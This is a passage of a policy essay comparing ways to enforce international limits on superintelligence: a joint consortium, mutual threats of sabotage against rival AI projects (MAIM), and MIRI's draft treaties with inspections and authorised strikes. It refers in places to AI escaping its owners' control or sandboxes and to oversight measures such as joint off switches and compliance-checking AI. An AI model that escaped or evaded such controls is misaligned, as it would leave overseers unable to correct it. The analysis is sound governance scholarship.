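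Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, describe the consortium as democratic oversight, in which research advances once world leaders and experts judge it safe. The leaders and experts would need a rule for settling disagreements, and Hausenloy and colleagues set none. That rule would largely determine who controlled the consortium. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to a UN panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If votes were allocated by computing power, the United States would have a majority by itself, and China could block a decision only if the treaty required more than 85 per cent of the votes. With one vote per country, states with hardly any advanced chips could outvote both. Neither power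 has an obvious reason to accept the arrangement that favours the other.

In 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*. It has three phases:

- countries pass laws and set up regulators that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years;
- international institutions keep those limits from collapsing under rivalry between states;
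- researchers develop a science of intelligence and methods for building powerful AI that people can control.

Besides licensing large models, countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can escape their environment or that have no predictable bounds. The plan also includes an international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). One reader compared the scheme to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Another objected that the ban on AI that improves AI would cover any system developers find through mathematical optimisation, including ChatGPT and almost every other system people find useful. With a rule that broad, the enforcer would have to choose which breaches to pursue, and an accused government would probably say the choice was political.

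Later proposals mostly divide these powers. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would reserve the riskiest permitted research for a joint laboratory, but give inspection and dispute settlement to separate bodies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which development would pause once a network of national AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Such a treaty is easier to sign than an immediate ban, since states give up nothing until the institutes make that judgment. But the argument over whether to stop would come when stopping was most urgent, and states would still have to enforce the pause themselves.

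Belfield (2025) proposes a more gradual route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would begin by evaluating models and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would start with a registry, then add random audits and controls built into the hardware. Countries would have to accept this oversight to buy the best chips, so any that refused would be shut out of that market from the start. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to merge their frontier projects into one, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase.

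### The case for a single enforcer

A single decision-maker should make fewer mistaken attacks than several rivals acting separately. Suppose five states watch a project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the project has crossed a red line. If any of them can attack alone, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If at least three have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. However, requiring a majority would also mean missing some real breaches. If each state recognises a real breach 80 per cent of the time, a majority would recognise about 94 per cent of them, while states acting alone would miss almost none. These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. The improvement would be smaller if the states were allies that shared intelligence and voted together.

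Governments might also find a rule easier to accept if it applies to every country. The consortium plan requires every national project to stop, including the leading country's, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. A state that trusts the central body to act also has less reason to attack a rival early on weak evidence. That trust would be hard to sustain if the body took months to decide or if the suspected state had a veto.

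Sharing the benefits would also make cheating less attractive. In the earlier model of repeated restraint, keeping the agreement was worth 3 per round. If a consortium's discoveries raised that to 4, the prize needed to tempt a state to cheat would rise from 174 to 274 if the state had a one-in-ten chance of winning, but only from 46 to 66 if it had an even chance. Shared medicines and cheap energy would therefore do more to deter the followers from cheating than the front-runner, which has the most to give up by joining.

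### Would a monopoly provoke its rivals?

Hendrycks and colleagues criticise what they call the Monopoly Strategy, in which one project tries to secure sole control of advanced AI. Their main target is an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would sabotage or attack it, so the project would cause a crisis instead of providing the intended security. They treat an international laboratory modelled on the Baruch Plan as a variant of the strategy that has attracted less interest from policymakers. They also believe that treaties fail without a threat of force behind them.

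Supporters of a consortium can reply that a laboratory is much less threatening to a country that helps run it. Hausenloy and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to champion it together, and suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. Baruch had a similar concern in 1946 and proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world. Members would also share the results, so they would have less to fear from the laboratory's success.

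This is a good reply as long as the main rivals belong. It doesn't work for a consortium that starts with the United States and a few friends, which is how Hausenloy and colleagues think the process might begin. Belfield's allied project has the same problem more severely, because China would watch its rivals pool their computing power for years before anyone offered it terms. It would be safer to bring China into the negotiations before any pooling, even if that meant a slower start.

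Membership also doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of the AI. Some supporters of a limit on computing power oppose any exemption for a consortium because an AI nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever builds it. The consortium's promise to stop when it cannot prove safety partly answers this objection. With no competitor close behind, it could keep that promise, which a company in a race may not be able to do. But governments that had paid for results would still put pressure on its directors, and no outside body would have the power to stop the consortium.

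### Where governments stand in 2026

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the General Assembly had created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance the month before. The panel gathers evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither has centralised control over AI.

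All 193 UN members had a seat at the dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at working level, with an adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any later session.

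China is more favourable to global institutions, but the one it has proposed would not enforce a limit. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later in Shanghai, its likely headquarters. Chinese officials say it is meant to help countries cooperate on innovation. It could also give China and developing countries a forum that Washington does not dominate. Nothing announced so far would let the organization inspect Chinese laboratories or punish Chinese companies.

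Wealthy democracies have not filled the gap. At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, adopted commitments on protecting children online, and discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Later that month the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Ten more partners joined, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, bringing the total to 24 signatories. A group like this could one day withhold chips from a country that broke an AI limit, but for now Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding and the summit's joint statement favours growth.

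In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting. Their governments hold most of the world's AI computing power, so direct talks between them are a more promising start than another global forum, but being concerned about a danger is very different from consenting to an outside enforcer. Klein and Patrick (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, predicted that many overlapping institutions would govern AI, some open to every state and others limited to like-minded ones. The 2026 summits fit that forecast well, and none of the bodies involved has the power to stop a training run.

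## Leaving enforcement to mutual threats of sabotage

Mutual sabotage deterrence relies on the intelligence agencies and armed forces that great powers already have. Governments do not give up authority to an international body, and they can act without first winning a vote. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known version.

### Why a state would hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues first claim that a superintelligence project endangers its owner's rivals whether or not the owner keeps control of it. For MAIM to work, rivals must also be able to find out what the project is doing and disable it, and they must prefer the risks of attacking to those of waiting. A government that believes all this about its rivals has little reason to start such a project.

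In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney apply the argument to the United States and China before criticising it. In their account of the argument, China would risk a war rather than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would slow its AI development rather than fight China. If each government knows this about the other, both slow down. The same would apply with the roles reversed if China took the lead.

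Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think states can already sabotage AI projects far more easily than they can protect them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives several reasons. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These are good reasons to think a determined state could do serious damage, but much weaker evidence that any state would.

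### From spying to open hostilities

The escalation ladder in the 2025 paper runs from mild to severe:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing;
2. covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, which the rival might mistake for an ordinary fault;
3. overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in a way its owner cannot miss;
4. military strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary;
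5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state can use the escalation ladder to show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. But the covert steps are poor warnings, because a developer that blames a failed training run on its own software will probably fix the software and try again. An overt attack is a clear warning, but because it is overt, the victim is more likely to retaliate.

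*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites three precedents for sabotaging a rival's weapons programme: the Allies' attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. The precedents make the lower steps of the escalation ladder believable, but they provide little evidence about whether China or the United States would openly attack the other's leading technology companies.

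### Keeping the standoff stable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to stay vulnerable in a similar way, by agreeing not to fortify their data centres. Building underground would be slow and very expensive. It would also look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and a rival might attack before the builders finished. One reader who defended their paper suggested that a state could enforce this rule alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre.

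Hendrycks and colleagues propose several other measures:

- Governments would make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- Companies would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to spare civilians if a strike ever came.
- Governments would track advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats of sabotage might not deter.
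- Inspectors would check whether a data centre was serving customers or developing a dangerous new system. AI systems could do some of this work and report only whether the site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets.
- Rivals could set up joint off switches, which would let them halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

A government could move its data centres away from cities without consulting anyone, but inspections and joint off switches would require long negotiations. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that only minimal forms of MAIM can work without new treaties, and that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. MAIM's main appeal, that it needs no treaty, therefore applies only to its less stable forms.

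Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state thieves, but weak enough for rival governments to see a project and sabotage it. It's hard to imagine a company aiming for that level, or an American president asking it to stay vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. A company under attack will fix the weaknesses it finds, and Barnett and Scher suggest that repeated sabotage could become impossible as defences improve.

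They also think the regime can last only if rivals can detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a state needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level. If a rival needs four months to notice, one month to decide and one month to act, the breakout time must be more than six months. States could shorten the response by letting each other monitor more, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

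But better AI would shorten the breakout time again, because a system that can do AI research might let its owner break out quickly even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher say states might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify. A standoff that is stable today could therefore become unstable even if nobody builds a new data centre.

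Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually. They hope that AI will make countries richer, that leaders will see more to gain from trade, and that relations will improve. States could then permit a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed way of sharing the benefits. This outcome is much like the consortium plan, except that the rivals would first spend years threatening each other, which could easily make them less willing to supervise anything together.

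### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) work between nuclear powers. They think MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are doubtful.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Situation with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually, so no single event stands out | Missing |
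| The victim can see an attack coming | States might hide or disperse a project, and outsiders struggle to judge how dangerous it is | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker could imitate another country's methods | Missing |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could disable | Doubtful |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move the work | Doubtful |
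| Nuclear weapons are very hard to lose control of | An advanced AI might escape its owner's control | Doubtful |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They say it does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would not wait for an attack before sabotaging a project they saw as an imminent threat. They say it does not depend on attribution either, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. They call such sabotage pre-emption, although international lawyers would usually call it prevention.

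The reply resolves much of the attribution problem, because a ruined training run is a setback whoever ruined it. But attribution still matters for communication. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. The rival can't learn whose line it crossed, though, if it doesn't know who acted.

The reply is less convincing on retaliation. Suppose China disabled the leading American project and carried on with its own. The United States would need to be able to disable the Chinese project, or the sabotage would decide the race in China's favour. The reader who defended the paper saw no reason why losing an AI project would stop a state from sabotaging its rival's. That is probably true while states rely on human hackers and missiles, but it could become false if the best tools for sabotage and for defence against it were the AI systems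 under attack.

Fear of retaliation could also stop a state from carrying out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to show that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out where the line is. But if the warnings protect the grid, they may also protect American data centres, which would make China's threat of sabotage much less credible.

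The red-line and visibility problems remain, whatever one thinks about retaliation. States may struggle to see what their rivals are developing, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. They are right, but a strategy in which each state must judge when to attack depends more on good information than most strategies do.

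### What a state loses by trying

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the state may have little to lose by going ahead.

A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Let p be the chance that a project gets through despite sabotage, V the net gain if it does, and c the money and effort wasted if it doesn't. Trying beats holding back when

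pV > (1−p)c, or V > c(1−p)/p.

If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, an attempt is worthwhile only if V is more than nine times c. A government that would lose $100 billion on a failed project would therefore try for any prize worth more than $900 billion, and world domination would surely be worth more than that. If sabotage stopped 99 attempts in 100, the threshold would rise to $9.9 trillion. Fear of losing control would again lower V.

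Rivals could also raise c by threatening to destroy the data centres or harm the country in other ways. This is deterrence by punishment, and it brings back the problem of retaliation. So the threats at the bottom of the ladder, which are the safest to carry out, also penalise a failed project least.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would make a bid for dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a state did make such a bid. The state would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. If rivals reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, it might choose a slower and safer method. And if it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, everyone would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a race in which sabotage happens, so a government that adopts MAIM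 should plan for having to carry out its threats, perhaps many times.

### Prediction or recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the 2025 paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a forecast of what states will do or advice about what they should do. The distinction matters because a forecast of sabotage can be correct even if the sabotage would be disastrous. If states are going to attack each other's projects anyway, it makes sense to manage the danger, but otherwise a government that announces threats of sabotage could create it.

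The authors both describe how states may behave and give advice. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the March 2025 post that introduced the paper, they wrote that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In a later version of the paper, states threaten sabotage instead, and the authors deny in a list of questions and answers that they advocate attacks. But the measures for keeping the standoff stable are plainly advice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation that Hendrycks directs, has told policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action". The strategy it meant was the paper's whole programme of deterrence, non-proliferation and competition.

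The paper on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) forecasts that states will be able to cripple rival AI projects, and will have a motive to do so if they see a large capability gap opening or a high risk of losing control. It also advises states to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage as technology changes. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might accept the forecast but reject the advice, by protecting its AI projects, concealing their progress and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. It would also keep open the possibility of an American victory, which the United States would have to give up under MAIM.

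Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over vulnerability, but to discourage conflict rather than to win a race. They propose making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt during the transition to AGI, so that attacking it is less tempting. They too draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers left their cities exposed to attack but protected many of their missiles. Strategists disagree about whether AI data centres resemble cities, whose exposure encourages caution, or missiles, whose exposure encourages a rival to strike first.

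### Whether governments see a threat

MAIM fails as a forecast if governments do not think AI is dangerous enough to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work, governments would have to see a large training run as something close to an act of war and be confident in that judgment, which is difficult when their own AI is only a few months behind.

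Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". This complacency would make preventive war less likely, but it would also leave states less prepared for AI that escapes control. They don't rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself.

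Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that hardly anyone in 1930 would have taken MAD seriously. They also argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuasion to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it, since that is already their job. This is persuasive for the lower part of the escalation ladder. An agency can prepare sabotage just in case it proves useful, but a head of government who orders a strike on another nuclear power has to believe that the alternative is worse.

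Opinion shifted somewhat in 2026. Gunitsky reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their sandboxes. Both statements express concern about current AI, but neither is a threat to attack an American project.

Policy researchers in Washington now treat sabotage as an ordinary subject. Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. According to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), Stokes wants the United States to begin preparing for China to reach AGI first, with options that include strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes also writes that a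 country that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

Somebody had to urge such preparations in August 2026, which is a reason to doubt that MAIM was already in force. The proposal, as Wilkins describes it, is also less mutual than MAIM, because a country following it would plan to sabotage others if it fell behind and to keep going if it was ahead, without accepting any limit on itself.

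### From threats to agreements

The most hopeful claim for MAIM is that it can lead to cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that states will not rush to build verification without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage gives them one, because a state that opens its data centres to inspection can show that it is not attempting an intelligence recursion and so avoid an attack. Inspections could then gradually replace spying.

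The threat of sabotage could just as easily lead a state to hide its AI work as to accept inspections. Inspections reassure a rival, but they also show it where to strike. A government will choose openness only if it trusts the rival not to misuse what the inspectors learn, or if hiding is too difficult. Hiding is hard while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, so Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a decent one for the next few years. It will weaken if developers learn to do the same work with less computing power or at many small sites.

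Domestic politics could also make it harder to negotiate under threat. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could portray an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. Both governments could more easily present inspections as a reciprocal deal if they agreed to them before either had issued a threat.

Barnett and Scher want early agreements against secrecy for a similar reason. If states began tracking the location of all AI chips now, a secret data centre would be much less likely later. Such agreements would help a sabotage regime to work and could also prepare for the coordinated halt that Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, prefer. Under a regime of sabotage threats, they rate the danger of war as high, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as medium, and misuse as low. Under a coordinated halt, they rate authoritarian rule as medium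 and the rest as low. These are judgments by people who favour a halt, but they give MAIM some credit compared with a race to build a national project, which they rate as worse on both control and authoritarian rule and no better on war.

The risk of loss of control stays at medium partly because commercial rivalry would continue even if the military rivalry ended. The United States and China might each become confident that the other would not seek domination, and still rush towards superintelligence for profit. Threats of sabotage would restrain them only if each feared an accident in the other's laboratory enough to attack to prevent it.

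There is little evidence so far that deterrence is leading to agreement on AI. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control deal between the United States and China. Nuclear arms control was also slow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came 23 years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold off superintelligence for "some years", so governments would have to reach an agreement much faster.

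## Pairing international inspectors with national enforcement

MIRI has drafted two hybrid designs, in which an international body inspects and judges but only states use force. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, Scher and colleagues reworked it into an agreement centred on the United States and China. Both texts ban superintelligence, cap the size of training runs, restrict AI research, and move large clusters of AI chips into declared data centres that inspectors can monitor. Both also allow members to attack a project that breaks the rules. The drafts differ mainly in who decides whether a breach has happened.

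### Fifteen votes or two

The September treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 states. The Security Council's five permanent members would always have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms. No state would have a veto. The Council could send inspectors into any member country with eight votes, so the elected states could approve an inspection even if all five permanent members objected. The five also couldn't block a meeting by staying away, because ten states make a quorum.

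The November agreement sets up a council of the United States and China. The two countries can add members later. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, proposes changes to the limits and collects information. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects which countries lead in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adjust when few countries have to consent.

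| Decision | September treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site | 8 of 15 council members | United States and China together |
| Find that a member broke the rules | Majority of the council | United States and China together |
| Condemn an attack afterwards | Majority of the council | United States and China together |
| Appoint the head of the technical staff | Two-thirds of the council | United States and China together |
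| Keep an emergency change to the limits beyond 30 days | Majority of the council | United States and China together |
| Amend the main text | Any member state can block it | United States and China together; other members have no vote |
| Attack a prohibited project | No vote needed | No vote needed |

### From suspicion to search

If American satellites detected heat from a large, undeclared computing site on a Chinese military base, either draft would have the United States notify China, the council and the head of the technical staff. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. The drafters halved this because digital developments spread quickly, and their notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that even five days may be too long.

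If the explanation doesn't satisfy the United States, it can ask the council to judge the matter. The council can call for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site. Neither draft sets a deadline for the council to vote on a challenge inspection. Once the council approves the search, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries have to approve the inspectors. A country can face at most 20 of these searches a year, unless the council changes the limit.

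If the council votes at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint. An accuser could skip the exchange of messages to save time, because credible information is enough to request an inspection. In Barnett and Scher's example of a secret project, a government needed a month to decide how to respond. The drafts could cut that to about a week, but they would do little to shorten the months it may take to notice the project.

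If the inspectors found a prohibited training run, the council could require closer monitoring, tell China to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack. Members would have to carry out anything that China refused to do. The council could also take the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but China could veto action in the Security Council.

Scher and colleagues hope that this timetable is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they attack. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and neither draft obliges a state to wait.

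### What Article XII permits

The clause on force is *Article XII* in both drafts, with almost the same wording. It authorises Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI development, seizure of chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware and the disabling of particular facilities. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group. The drafts base these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a claim that many international lawyers would dispute.

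A member may act on "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. Neither draft defines credible evidence, so the attacker decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so the attacker has to show only that a project broke a limit, not that anyone meant to build a superintelligence. The presumption makes sense if nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. It also means that a company that exceeded the limit by mistake could become a target, although the action would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

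Force is a last resort, so a state should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could easily become the norm, since a government frightened enough to bomb a data centre will almost certainly believe that time is short.

Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or changing a government. At the start, or as soon as security permits, they must publish a statement explaining the action's protective purpose, identifying the targeted activities and assets, and promising to stop once specified conditions are met.

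An action has to end as soon as any one of the following happens:

- the international body certifies that the prohibited activity has ceased;
- somebody verifies that the owner has surrendered or destroyed the chips or other assets;
- the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

Members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. Non-members make no such promise, and a member under attack could say that the action wasn't measured. Afterwards the council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it wasn't, the council can impose the same penalties on the attacker as on any other violator.

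### Vetoing a finding against oneself

Under the November agreement, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The text requires consensus for challenge inspections and for all "proactive" council decisions, and it does not require an accused member to stand aside. The consensus rule also lets either country block a ruling that its own attack was unjustified. The two countries are the council's only members, so it could hardly arbitrate neutrally between them. It might serve as the neutral arbitrator that MIRI's summary of the agreement suggests in a dispute between other countries, such as Brazil and France.

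Making the accused country stand aside wouldn't solve this, because on a council of two only the accuser would be left to vote. The council would need several more members whom both countries considered reasonably independent, and the two might struggle to agree on any.

The September treaty has no veto, but an accused council member could still vote in its own case. That member could also reject every proposed inspector, which both drafts try to prevent by having the technical staff keep lists of inspectors whom members have already approved.

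### Two powers and everyone else

If China vetoed the search of its military base, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and choose between sanctions, an attack and doing nothing, much as it would under MAIM. The resemblance is deliberate, as Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They would gather chips into a few places partly so that rivals could disable them more easily. Members would also update a register of the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster at least every 90 days. The technical body would pass the register to both the United States and China, in effect giving each a list of targets in the other country.

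The agreement has an important advantage over MAIM. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it, both countries could keep developing AI as long as neither made a bid for dominance, so a country that sabotaged its rival might win the race. Under the agreement, both would already have stopped well short of superintelligence, so an attacker with no secret project of its own would gain much less. The attacker could also cite a written limit instead of a red line it had drawn itself.

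MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the arrangement to a wartime alliance. The post argues that deterrence alone can't prevent superintelligence because some powerful actors will find the prize too tempting, so states must make it impossible to build. It argues that old enemies can cooperate on this, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany. The comparison helps explain why rivals might accept large sacrifices, but Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat at all. The post accepts that the danger may not look clear, external or defeatable. It also notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat, and a halt on AI might have to last for decades.

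The alliance describes much better how the two powers would treat everyone else. Together they could order a search in any other member country, which would have no vote. Any member may use Article XII, so a regional power could bomb its neighbour's data centre based on its own reading of the evidence. Washington and Beijing could then jointly condemn it, though neither could face such a ruling without its own consent.

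In a post, MIRI proposes putting pressure on countries outside the agreement from the start by denying them AI chips and chip-making equipment and banning imports of their AI services. If they moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. This could work well against most countries. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

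The same pressure would be much weaker against either founder. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, before the notice period ends, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. It remains open to attack after it leaves. A small country might comply, but it's hard to picture the United States or China dismantling its AI industry to leave an agreement it no longer trusted. MIRI acknowledges that countries with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and race if they doubt that anyone can stop a rogue project, and the United States and China fit that description better than any other country.

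So the November agreement amounts to mutual deterrence between two powers and joint enforcement against the rest, with agreed limits and far better information than MAIM offers. The September treaty is closer to this than its voting rules suggest. A majority could find the United States in breach, but only China or another strong state could do much about it. The majority rule would still be useful because it would let the council order a search that the accused opposed and censure an attack that the evidence didn't justify. But an American government that rejects any centralised international control of AI is very unlikely to sign the treaty.

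### What inspectors add to a state's own intelligence

Satellites can't show how a data centre is using its chips. To find out, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work elsewhere to check the owner's account. They could also interview researchers, and auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from banned research.

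Under the September draft treaty, the agency's own staff review medium-sized training runs, and a run may go ahead if they haven't replied within 30 days. The agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a breach. Under the November draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve a run in writing before it starts, and the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. Neither government would have to trust an international official's summary, but each would learn a great deal about the other's industry.

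Inspectors depend on intelligence agencies to tell them about undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own spy service because that would be unprecedented and states already have good reason to watch one another. For places that foreign agencies can't penetrate, such as military bases, the drafts rely partly on whistleblowers. The drafts override non-disclosure agreements, forbid retaliation and promise asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues also considered cash rewards, but worried that these would look like paying people to betray their countries.

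A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an inspection could matter. Suppose US officials believe there is a 10 per cent chance that a Chinese site is breaking the rules. US intelligence agencies correctly flag 80 per cent of real breaches and wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant sites. If they flag this site, the chance of a breach rises to 47 per cent, which is a very weak basis for an air strike. If inspectors then visit, and they recognise 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly report 2 per cent of compliant sites, an adverse report would raise the chance to 98 per cent and a clean one would lower it to 8 per cent.

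A veto would leave the United States somewhere in between. An innocent country may also refuse a search to protect other secrets at its military bases. If guilty states refused nine times in ten and innocent ones four times in ten, a refusal would raise the chance of a breach from 47 to 67 per cent. That is high enough to frighten a government, but an attack would still have a one-in-three chance of hitting an innocent site. The right to block a search is therefore more dangerous than the right to block a verdict, because a government that has seen good evidence hardly needs the council's help to interpret it.

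### The costs the drafters admit

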